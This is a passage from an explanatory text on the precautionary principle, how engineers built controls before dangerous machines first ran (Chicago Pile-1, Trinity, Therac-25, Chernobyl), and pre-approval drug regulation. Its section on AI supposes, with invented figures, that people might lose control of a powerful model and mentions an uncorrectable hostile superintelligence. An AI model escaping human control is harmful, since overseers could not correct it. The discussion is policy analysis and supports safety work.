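Another way to avoid the contradiction is to apply the principle to fewer cases. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed this in 2006, drawing on John Rawls's discussion in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) of when it makes sense to follow the maximin rule. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In everyday life this is far too cautious. A person who followed it would never drive to a wedding, because the worst possible outcome of driving is death.

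Rawls thought the rule became reasonable under special conditions. As Steel describes Gardiner's version, there are four:

- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
- The precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative might end in catastrophe.

Gardiner also required the threats to be realistic, which excludes most of the dangers that Manson's objection depends on. The contradiction Sunstein identified also disappears, because a precaution that might itself cause a catastrophe doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions.

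Steel thinks Gardiner succeeds only by choosing easy cases. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to work, almost any sensible rule supports it. Real policy usually involves precautions that require large sacrifices and may fail, and there the rules lead to different choices. Suppose that building a technology gains 100 if it is safe and loses 60 if it is dangerous, while not building it gains and loses nothing. Someone following maximin would not build, because losing 60 is the worst outcome. Another cautious rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest possible shortfall from what the best choice would have given. Not building could fall short by 100 and building by at most 60, so someone following this rule would build. Gardiner's four conditions don't help people choose between these rules when a precaution requires a large sacrifice.

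In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors would reserve the principle for risks of ruin, meaning total and irreversible harm such as human extinction. They focus on whether the harm can spread. They would leave nuclear power to ordinary risk analysis, because even a terrible accident damages a limited area. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, because these might spread through ecosystems worldwide and do damage that nobody could contain. Where ruin is possible, they would require an activity's proponents to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

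This gives Taleb and his co-authors an answer to Sunstein. A society can recover from the ordinary losses that a precaution causes, but it can't recover from ruin. Adding up costs and benefits hides this difference because it treats ruin as merely a very large loss.

The approach depends on sorting dangers correctly, and its main example, genetically modified crops, shows how hard that is. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and found no good evidence that the genetically modified crops on the market were more dangerous to human health than conventional ones. Taleb could reply that a few decades of safe consumption reveal little about a rare disaster in an ecosystem. But almost any new technology would fail that test, since nobody can be nearly certain about rare events. The rule also gives no answer when both options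 carry a risk of ruin, so someone still has to compare the probabilities.

### Making the principle consistent

Steel thinks the answer is proportionality, defined more exactly than the European Commission defined it. Many defenders point out that applying the principle can mean milder measures than a ban. The OECD, for example, suggests that its imaginary regulator could have allowed small trials of steam engines and reviewed the effects regularly. Steel agrees but adds that mild measures can also do harm, so mildness alone doesn't remove the contradiction.

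His solution has two requirements, which he calls consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution it also forbids. Anyone proposing a precaution has to state how bad a harm must be, and how much evidence of it there must be, to justify acting, and then test the precaution's own side effects against the same two conditions. If the side effects meet both, that version can't justify the precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass.

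Suppose a precautionary rule recommends phasing out any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Large greenhouse gas emissions meet that description because they could cause catastrophic climate change. Cutting them gradually would be expensive, but if the expense could not plausibly lead to a catastrophe, the rule recommends the cuts without also forbidding them. The rule could not recommend stopping all fossil fuel use overnight, because that might cause mass starvation.

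Steel's test is the most useful of the replies because it covers costly precautions and doesn't require certainty that they will work. But people can still disagree about which mechanisms are plausible, and someone who wants a particular answer can look for the damage condition that produces it. The test at least makes that choice visible, because everyone must apply the same standard to the technology and to the precaution.

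Sunstein's objection concerns what the principle recommends in practice. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to prove that no version of it can be a reasonable decision rule where lives are at stake. He took its basic idea to be that when two options could end in equally bad fatal outcomes, the one less likely to do so is better. He then showed that no ranking of options can obey this rule and also meet a few requirements he considered reasonable.

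Most of the inconsistency comes from one of these requirements, which is roughly that some reduction in the chance of disaster would exactly make up for an option's losing some of its ordinary benefits. Suppose that reducing the chance from 2% to 1% exactly makes up for losing £1 billion. The safer option and the richer option are then equally good. But Peterson's precautionary rule implies that the safer option is better, which contradicts this.

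*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, a reply in the journal Risk Analysis, disputes three premises of Peterson's proof. One objection is that people may be unable to compare lives and other goods precisely enough for any reduction in risk to exactly offset a loss of money. The reply also disputes Peterson's treatment of uncertainty and his account of the principle itself. Even if the proof stands, it applies most clearly to rules that always put safety first. The European Commission's version doesn't obviously fall into that group, because it asks officials to weigh costs and benefits.

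In a later article, Peterson suggested that the principle should guide what people believe instead of what they do, so that when the evidence is unclear, they prefer wrongly believing that something is dangerous to wrongly believing that it is safe. Steel describes a related argument that how much evidence scientists need depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist who accepts that a chemical is safe is therefore also making a judgement about acceptable risk. If that is right, deciding where to place the burden of proof is partly an ethical choice that more data can't settle.

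### One decision about AI under two versions

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has to decide whether to train a model much stronger than any before it. Training the model now would speed up medical research and save 200,000 lives over the next two years. There is also some chance, which nobody can estimate well, that people would lose control of the model and a billion would die. If the company waits two years, engineers will finish controls that remove the danger, but the 200,000 people will die in the meantime.

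Under a weak version modelled on the Rio Declaration, the company must not put off cost-effective safety measures merely because the danger is unproven. That probably covers measures that cost little compared with training, such as extra tests and better protection against theft. It doesn't settle whether the company should go ahead with training, because people can disagree about whether a two-year wait is cost-effective.

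To settle that, the company needs at least a rough estimate of the probability. Waiting saves more lives on average if the chance of catastrophe is above 200,000 divided by a billion, or 0.02%. If two years of work would remove only a tenth of the danger, the chance would have to be above 0.2%. To justify going ahead, the company would therefore have to show that the chance is below these very small figures, not just that catastrophe is unlikely, or else that waiting would achieve almost nothing.

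A strong version of the principle, modelled on Wingspread, would stop the company, since training threatens human health and the company can't prove that it is safe. But waiting also threatens human health, and a government that ordered the company to wait couldn't prove that waiting was harmless, so the principle forbids the order too. If it chose to wait, the company could argue that disease killed those 200,000 people and that it only failed to save them. The same argument is less convincing from a government that forces the company to wait.

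Steel's consistency test resolves the contradiction if the rule covers only catastrophes that kill at least 100 million people. Training could plausibly cause one, whereas waiting would lead to 200,000 deaths, so the rule recommends waiting. The contradiction returns if waiting could also lead to a catastrophe on that scale. A less careful rival might train a similar model first, or the model might have helped to stop a severe pandemic. Anyone who accepts a theoretical argument about losing control of AI must also accept equally good theoretical arguments about rivals and pandemics. Efficiency then favours the precaution with the fewest drawbacks among those that work. If training in steps, with tests between them, would prevent the catastrophe as reliably as a two-year wait, the company should train in steps.

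This decision doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions. Waiting leads to 200,000 deaths, and the company can't be sure that waiting will prevent the catastrophe when rivals can go ahead. If losing control could mean extinction, the approach of Taleb and his co-authors applies and requires the company to wait, whatever the benefits.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the worst the model could do were to help with a cyberattack that killed 10,000 people, training it would save more lives than would be lost, even if the attack were certain. People who disagree about precaution in AI are often thinking of different harms.

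### The dispute over AI

Opponents of precaution in AI mostly think about ordinary harms and large benefits. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin published *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. They argue that the principle leads to rules that slow innovation and discourage people from using AI, which holds back economic growth, social progress and national competitiveness. They would replace it with an "innovation principle", under which governments assume that most new technology is beneficial and deal with problems as they appear.

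Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends a similar view in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. This rule also has a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy, but Thierer sets them the opposite way from Wingspread and puts the burden of proof on the objector.

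Like Wildavsky's trial and error, Thierer's default suits harms that people can notice and correct. If the harm is irreversible, the compelling evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Castro and McLaughlin's assumption about most technology has the same weakness, because most technologies can be beneficial even if a particular one is extremely dangerous.

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more technical objection. It argues that the precautionary methods regulators developed for older "big data" systems don't suit large language models, which work differently. It recommends regulating specific applications case by case instead of making general rules for all AI. That could be sensible for a model that gives medical advice, where the danger depends on how people use it. But an application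 exists only after somebody has trained the model, so such rules come too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use.

Supporters of precaution start from gaps in scientific knowledge. Botes (2023), in *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, prefers the principle to the risk categories in the EU's draft AI law for research that combines AI with human genetics. She argues that legislation takes years, while the principle lets officials respond quickly to a danger they don't yet understand. The draft defined AI so broadly that it might have covered a pocket calculator. Her criticism of the draft is reasonable, but officials with wide discretion can be unpredictable, and companies need to know in advance what evidence those officials will accept.

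Ethics Unwrapped doubts that the principle can settle whether to continue developing AI, because experts disagree too much about the dangers and the benefits, which already include help with developing vaccines and predicting protein structures. It still values the advice to anticipate damage rather than repair it afterwards. But the principle exists for cases where the science is unsettled, so disagreement among experts is a weaker objection than it seems. The harder problem is choosing how much evidence of danger should be enough to justify precaution.

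*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim, that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even without scientific certainty. The paper distinguishes technologies whose risks scientists agree on, technologies with possible risks of unclear likelihood, and technologies for which scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all. It puts human extinction caused by AI in the last group and argues that the precautionary principle still applies. It bases the duty to regulate on two claims together: that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life obliges states to protect people from threats. It adds that humanity may get only one chance, because people who had lost control of a hostile superintelligence could not correct the mistake.

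The first step of this argument is contested. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, ruling on hormones in beef, found it unclear whether states had widely accepted the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law. In 2000 the European Commission claimed that it had become one. Botes, who supports the principle, reports that there is still no global consensus on its legal status.

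Even if courts accepted the duty, they would still have to decide what it requires. A state might claim to comply by funding safety research or demanding reports from AI companies, without stopping anyone from training a dangerous model.

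## How engineers build controls in before first operation

Even a government with a duty to take precautions can only demand controls that somebody knows how to make. Engineers have sometimes had controls ready before a dangerous machine first ran, as they did with Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started it on 2 December 1942 in a squash court under a stadium at the University of Chicago. They had no earlier reactor to copy and no regulator to satisfy, since nuclear licensing began only after the war.

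### Building the first reactor layer by layer

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Whether this chain reaction continues depends on the reproduction factor, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady rate, and physicists call the pile critical. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so its reproduction factor is higher.

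The builders therefore had to keep the pile from becoming critical while they were stacking it. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), they first built about thirty smaller piles, each too small to sustain a reaction, and used them to measure how well the materials worked. In November they began the full-size pile. It was a rough sphere of graphite bricks, which slow neutrons, with lumps of uranium in alternate layers.

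Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes how the team worked out the critical size in advance. Uranium gives off a few neutrons on its own, and the pile multiplied them. Every night the builders left indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity. The activity would rise towards infinity as the pile approached the critical size, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity to get a number that would fall to zero at the critical point.

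| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two rows reaches zero at about layer 56, where Fermi put the critical point. Lines through earlier rows reach zero too soon; the line through the rows for layers 25 and 36, for example, reaches zero at about layer 50. The error was on the safe side, because anyone relying on the early figures would have become careful several layers sooner than necessary.

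In addition to using the forecast, the builders pushed strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile well before they reached the critical layer. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's wartime history of the project, says that they took the strips out once a day, with precautions, to check how close the pile was to critical. Any one strip was enough to keep the finished pile below critical. The builders had planned about 75 layers but stopped at 57, one more than they needed.

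### The afternoon of 2 December

The pile had three sets of control rods. An electric motor moved one set, which could also go in automatically. George Weil, a physicist on the floor of the court, moved another rod by hand. A weight pulled the emergency rod, which the team called "Zip", towards the pile, and a rope tied to the balcony held it back. Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope. In case all the rods failed, three men waited on a platform above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* gives their nickname as the "suicide squad".

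Weil drew his rod out a little at a time. After each step the neutron count rose and levelled off. Fermi predicted each level before the count reached it, so every step tested his understanding of the pile while the pile was still safe. Just before lunch an automatic rod slammed in because somebody had set its trigger too low. In the afternoon Weil pulled his rod out another foot, and this time the count kept climbing.

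The pile ran for 28 minutes and reached about half a watt, which OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, describes as barely enough for a small light bulb. In the department's history, Fermi ended the run by ordering Zip in, but Fermi's own report says the automatic safety device ended it. Ten days later the team ran the pile at 200 watts and went no higher, because more power would have sent too much radiation outside the building.

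The controls turned out to be more elaborate than the pile needed. The engineers who built them wrote in an appendix to Fermi's report that they had designed them that way because they knew so little about how a pile would behave. The pile was so easy to regulate by hand that they hardly used the automatic circuit.

### Why there was time to act

Regulating the pile was easy because a few neutrons appear late. Most neutrons from a split uranium nucleus, called prompt neutrons, appear almost at once. About 0.65% are delayed because they come from fragments of the nucleus that take time to decay. The delay averages 12.5 seconds, according to *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, part of an American training handbook for reactor staff.

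Suppose a pile has an excess reactivity of 0.001, so each generation of neutrons is about 0.1% larger than the last. Suppose also that a prompt neutron takes about a millisecond to cause another fission, which is generous because the handbook gives much shorter times. If every neutron were prompt, a thousand generations would pass each second, and power would grow by a factor of 1.001^1000, or about 2.72, every second.

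With delayed neutrons the result is very different. The prompt neutrons can't keep the reaction going alone, because 0.65% of each generation is missing and the excess is only 0.1%. The reaction has to wait for the late ones before it can grow. The time it takes for power to grow by a factor of e, which engineers call the reactor period, is then roughly

T ≈ (β − ρ) / (λρ)

Here β is the delayed share (0.0065), ρ is the excess reactivity (0.001) and λ is the rate at which the fragments decay (about 0.08 per second). This gives 0.0055 / 0.00008, or about 70 seconds. The *Lecture 17 notes* from a Brigham Young University course give 83 seconds for the same case, using a simpler approximation.

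The formula also fits the Chicago pile. With every strip removed, its reproduction factor was about 1.0006. Putting 0.0006 into the formula gives a period of about two minutes, which is what Fermi measured.

The pile's safety rods took about two seconds to go in, and the motor-driven regulating rod took twenty. The table shows how much the power would grow in those times if the excess reactivity were 0.001. The figures with delayed neutrons leave out a quick initial jump in power of about 18%.

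| Time before the control acts | Growth if all neutrons were prompt | Growth with delayed neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 7 times | 3% |
| 20 seconds | 490 million times | 34% |
| 60 seconds | about 10²⁶ times | 2.4 times |

This delay is a natural property of uranium fission, not something engineers designed. Physicists had discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, so Fermi knew about them. If uranium had released only prompt neutrons, a man with an axe would have been too slow to stop the reaction.

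The delay helps only while the excess reactivity stays below 0.0065. Above that point the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction alone, and the reactor is "prompt critical". According to *Stable Period Equation*, from the same handbook, power could then rise by several thousand per cent in less than a second, so operators never let the reactivity come close. In an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the power multiplies by 2 × 10⁸⁶ in one second, though a real reactor would melt or blow apart long before then. The Chicago team stopped one layer past the critical point, which kept the excess below a tenth of the prompt-critical level even with every rod out.

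Engineers can sometimes work close to prompt criticality, but they can't rely on a person to react in time. During the war, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico dropped a block of uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, their report on the experiment, describes prompt critical conditions that lasted about a hundredth of a second. Gravity pulled the block out the other side and ended the reaction. Some research reactors, known as TRIGA reactors, are designed to go prompt critical. Their fuel absorbs fewer slow neutrons as it heats up, so the reaction shuts itself down.

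Knowing the theory did not protect people who left out the physical control. In May 1946, Louis Slotin, who had helped build the controls for the Chicago pile, was demonstrating a plutonium core at Los Alamos. He was using a screwdriver to hold apart two half-shells that reflected neutrons back into the core. The screwdriver slipped and the core went prompt critical. Slotin knocked the upper shell away almost immediately, which probably saved others in the room, but he died of radiation sickness nine days later.

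### A danger that no rod could stop

The same wartime project raised a danger for which nobody could build a control. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, it could spread through the whole atmosphere. The only possible precaution was to show beforehand that this would not happen.

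*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated before the first test that the bomb would produce too little heat and pressure to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so he could not rule it out by experiment. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, and Arthur Compton, head of the Chicago project, agreed that they needed more experiments. They pressed ahead anyway because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

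The Trinity test took place in July 1945. By then Emil Konopinski had shown that the air could not ignite, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), though Fermi jokingly took bets on it in the final hours. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report in 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The losses were always larger than the gains, and they called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor".

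Konopinski and his colleagues lacked measurements, so they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They used the size of the nitrogen nucleus to estimate how often two nuclei would react. Scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured the real rate in the early 1950s, and it was lower. The pessimistic estimate had allowed Konopinski and his colleagues to reach a sound conclusion without the exact figure. But the safety factor shrank at higher temperatures, and they warned that much larger bombs might reduce it further. They also wanted more research because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

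In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan describes asking Bethe about the Trinity test decades later. Bethe said it had never occurred to him that the atmosphere would catch fire. Compton remembered it differently, according to the writer Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that he had approved the test after putting the odds of such a fire at slightly less than one in three million. Her report is second-hand and came 14 years after the test, so it is weak evidence of what anyone calculated at the time. But if the figure was right, the risk was not trivial, because about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945 and a one in three million chance of killing them all is equivalent to nearly 800 deaths on average.

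A calculation like this also depends on the expertise of the people checking it. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to release about 6 megatons. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations and finds it worrying that the ignition calculation relied on the same kind of expertise. The comparison is fair, but ruling out ignition requires only a safe upper limit, not the accurate answer needed to predict a yield. That limit can still be wrong if scientists overlook a reaction altogether, as the Castle Bravo scientists effectively did with lithium.

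### Controls that work when something breaks

The emergency controls on the Chicago pile were fail-safe, meaning that if they failed, the pile would be left in a safe state. An electromagnet held each automatic safety rod out of the pile against the pull of a weight. If the current stopped for any reason, including a power cut, the weight pulled the rod in. Any of three separate detectors could break a circuit called the "SCRAM" line, and a break anywhere in it sent in every rod. Otis's lift brake used the same idea. The pull of the rope held the brake off, so the brake engaged if the rope broke.

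Fail-safe design has drawbacks. A faulty detector can stop a machine that is working properly, as the automatic rod stopped Fermi's reactor before lunch. If this happens often, operators are tempted to disable the control. Fail-safe design also requires a state in which the machine is safe, and an aircraft in flight can't simply stop as a lift can.

A modern power reactor is harder to make safe than the Chicago pile because it remains dangerous after it is shut down. Just after the control rods go in, it still produces about 6 or 7% of its full heat, because the fragments of split nuclei continue to decay. In March 2011, the running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. A tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators that ran the cooling pumps, and three reactor cores melted.

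Engineers therefore use defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that one failure is not enough to cause an accident. In 1996 advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency set out five levels for nuclear plants:

1. Prevent faults through careful design and operation.
2. Detect faults and bring the plant back to normal.
3. Use safety systems to control the accidents that designers have foreseen.
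4. Limit the damage if the accident is worse than that.
5. Protect people outside the plant, for example by evacuating them.

If safety layers fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is the product of their individual chances of failure. If each of three layers fails once in every 100 times it is needed, that chance is 1 in 100 × 100 × 100, or one in a million. But if 5% of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a flood or a shared design mistake, the combined chance is about 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times higher even though each layer is as reliable as before.

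Engineers usually remedy this by making the layers work in different ways. A jammed motor would not have stopped Hilberry from cutting the rope, and a crack that blocked every rod would not have stopped the men from pouring in their cadmium solution. Fukushima had numerous backup generators, but many stood where the same wave could reach them.

### How reliable a control has to be

IEC 61508, an international standard first published in 1998, sets reliability targets for electronic safety controls, such as a sensor and valve that shut off a chemical plant's fuel. It sorts these controls into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The standard expresses the target as the chance that a control fails when needed if it has to act no more than once a year, and as the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or all the time.

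| Level | Failures when needed (rarely used control) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

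Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the harm. Suppose the pressure in a tank would rise dangerously once every ten years, and the company will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 50,000 years. The control may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, so it has to meet SIL 3. To use this method, engineers have to estimate how often the danger will arise, which is easier for a kind of tank that companies have used for decades.

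Showing that a control meets its target is harder than choosing the target. To be 95% confident that a control fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an engineer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. An engineer would have to run a single device in continuous use for about 34,000 years to show by testing alone that it meets SIL 4. In practice, engineers calculate a control's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, such as relays and valves, and test many of those parts at once.

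That approach doesn't suit software, because software doesn't wear out. A program with a mistake in it fails every time the conditions that trigger the mistake occur, and nobody knows in advance how often that will be. The standard therefore mainly specifies how people should write, review and test software, with stricter methods at higher levels. Following these methods is good evidence that the developers took care, but weaker evidence that the program will achieve a particular failure rate.

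### Boilers: decades of use before good controls

The history of steam boilers is strong evidence against the idea that controls must come first. High-pressure steam engines spread after 1800, when James Watt's patents expired. Watt had opposed high pressure as too dangerous. Boilers exploded in factories, on steamboats and on railways throughout the 19th century. In 1865 the steamboat Sultana blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58. Massachusetts then passed a boiler law, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed the code that became the model for most American states.

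The safety valve had been available since Denis Papin invented it around 1680, but some operators weighted it or tied it down to get more pressure. A valve also cannot stop a corroded boiler plate from bursting at normal pressure. Many people also misunderstood why boilers exploded. One popular theory was that water broke down on overheated metal and produced explosive hydrogen. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested this theory in the 1830s and rejected it.

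Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who studies software safety, compares this history with her field in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1994). She argues that in both cases people began using a powerful technology before they understood it well enough to make it safe.

The history of boilers can support either side of the argument. A ban until 1914 would have delayed the enormous benefits of steam power by a century. Each explosion was also local, so survivors could learn from it, as Wildavsky recommended. But even without a ban, inspectors could have enforced working valves and sound plates much earlier, and in 1852 Congress did require inspections and pressure tests on passenger steamboats. For much of the century, the main obstacle to safety was that owners did not have to use the controls that existed.

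### Therac-25: removing a control that worked

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it needed a beam about 100 times stronger, with a metal target in its path to absorb most of the energy. If the strong beam came on without the target, the patient received a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had physical interlocks that prevented this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

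Between 1985 and 1987, Therac-25 radiation therapy machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died from the effects. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the causes in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and changed the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, the machine could end up with a mixture of X-ray and electron settings. In another fault, a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a safety check.

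The Therac-20 had contained a similar fault, but nobody had noticed because its interlocks prevented harm. The software's good record on the older machine was misleading because it reflected the performance of the software and the interlocks together.

The manufacturer had also done a safety analysis in 1983, which put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. According to Leveson and Turner, the analysis gave no justification for the number. Someone independent would have needed to ask where the figure came from. A requirement to state a failure rate would not have helped, because the company already had one.

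### Chernobyl: a control that added power

Chernobyl's reactor 4, in Soviet Ukraine, had plenty of control rods, but their design was flawed. Each rod had a section of graphite below the section that absorbed neutrons. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. When the rod came back in, the graphite first pushed out that water. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up for the first few seconds.

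In normal operation this mattered little, because many rods were already partly inserted. On the night of 26 April 1986 the operators had withdrawn nearly all of them to keep the reactor running at low power. They were testing whether a slowing turbine could run the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. Earlier tests had failed to confirm that it could, although the reactor had been in service since 1983. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods needed about 18 seconds to insert fully, but within a few seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

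In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers concluded that the shutdown itself may well have been decisive. The reactor had another flaw, which was that its reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. Soviet engineers had seen the control rods add power in 1983 tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. They had planned changes but had not made them at Chernobyl, and the operators there did not understand the danger.

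The reactor would have met a rule that only required it to have an emergency shutdown system. To catch the fault, a regulator would have had to require proof that the system worked in every state the operators could put the reactor in.

### Three conditions for designing a control in advance

These cases suggest that engineers can design a reliable control before a machine first operates if they have a tested theory of how it fails, the failure is slow enough for the control to interrupt, and they can run safe tests below the danger point that predict what happens above it.

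The theory has to explain how the machine fails as well as how it works. Owners of early boilers knew how to make steam drive an engine but not why boilers burst, so they could not tell which precautions mattered. Fermi's theory described both the working pile and the runaway reaction, and he had checked it on smaller piles. An incomplete theory can still be useful if engineers know whether its errors overstate or understate the danger. The physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere didn't know the fusion rate, but they had good reason to think their estimate was too high.

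A faster control can catch a faster failure. A car crash is over in about a tenth of a second, far too fast for the driver to react, but an airbag can inflate in a third of that time. A machine that fails faster than its operators can think therefore needs an automatic control, and the designer has to decide beforehand what should trigger it. The control also has to act before the damage becomes irreversible, which may be long before anyone notices it. At Chernobyl, the shutdown took 18 seconds, too slow to stop a surge that took only a few.

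Safe tests are possible when a machine behaves in a related way on both sides of the danger point. The physics of a pile does not change when it becomes critical, so counts from 54 layers could be used to predict what would happen at 56. Boiler inspectors instead fill a boiler with cold water and raise the pressure to about one and a half times the working limit. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that bursts during this test releases little energy, even though the pressure is higher than in normal use. The test would not reveal a weakness that appears only when the metal is hot, so inspectors still need a theory of what it misses.

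A machine that meets only some of the conditions may still be safe enough to build, but its builders need another form of protection. They can make the worst failure physically impossible, as the designers of TRIGA fuel tried to do, or test the machine far from other people. Distance protects only against harm that stays in one place. Oppenheimer's team could protect people from the Trinity blast by testing in a desert, but distance would not have protected anyone if the atmosphere had caught fire.

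## How regulators make the builder prove safety first

Nineteenth-century boiler owners could buy a working safety valve, but many tied it down because nobody stopped them. Requiring approval in advance removes that choice by putting the burden of proof on the builder, who may not move to the next stage until a regulator accepts evidence that the work is safe enough. The law has to specify which stages need approval, how strong the evidence must be, who produces it, and when the regulator may refuse or withdraw permission. The United States added these provisions to its medicines law over 25 years, mostly after people had died because one was missing.

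### A medicine that nobody had to test

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. It did not test whether the mixture was poisonous, and no law required it to. A few simple animal tests would have shown the danger, and medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. The mixture killed 105 people, according to the medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995).

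The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seized the medicine for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol. It had no power to seize the medicine for being deadly, so if the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case. Almost all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search. They recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, and the rest, less than six gallons, had caused all the deaths.

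After President Roosevelt signed a bill replacing the old drug law in June 1938, a manufacturer had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to FDA's *Part II 1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*.

Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes two gaps in the new law. First, the FDA had only 60 days, extendable to 180, to reject an application. If it did nothing, the company could start selling, so an overworked regulator approved drugs by default. Second, the law exempted drugs that doctors were testing, and hardly anyone supervised those tests.

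### Thalidomide and the first human trial

The second gap mattered when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because she thought the tests were inadequate. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug harmed babies in the womb. It has caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

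Kelsey could stop the company from selling thalidomide but not from handing it out. According to Seidman, the company had distributed more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Doctors did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental, and 624 of the patients were reported as pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to women who took tablets from American supplies early in pregnancy. The FDA links 17 such births in the United States to the drug. The approval rule had worked at the stage it covered, but the harm came earlier. A rule for AI that applied only at release would likewise not cover internal use.

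Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962. Companies could no longer sell a new drug simply because the FDA had not objected; the FDA now had to approve it. They had to prove in well-controlled studies that the drug was effective as well as safe, and to report serious side effects after approval. They also needed permission before the first human trial.

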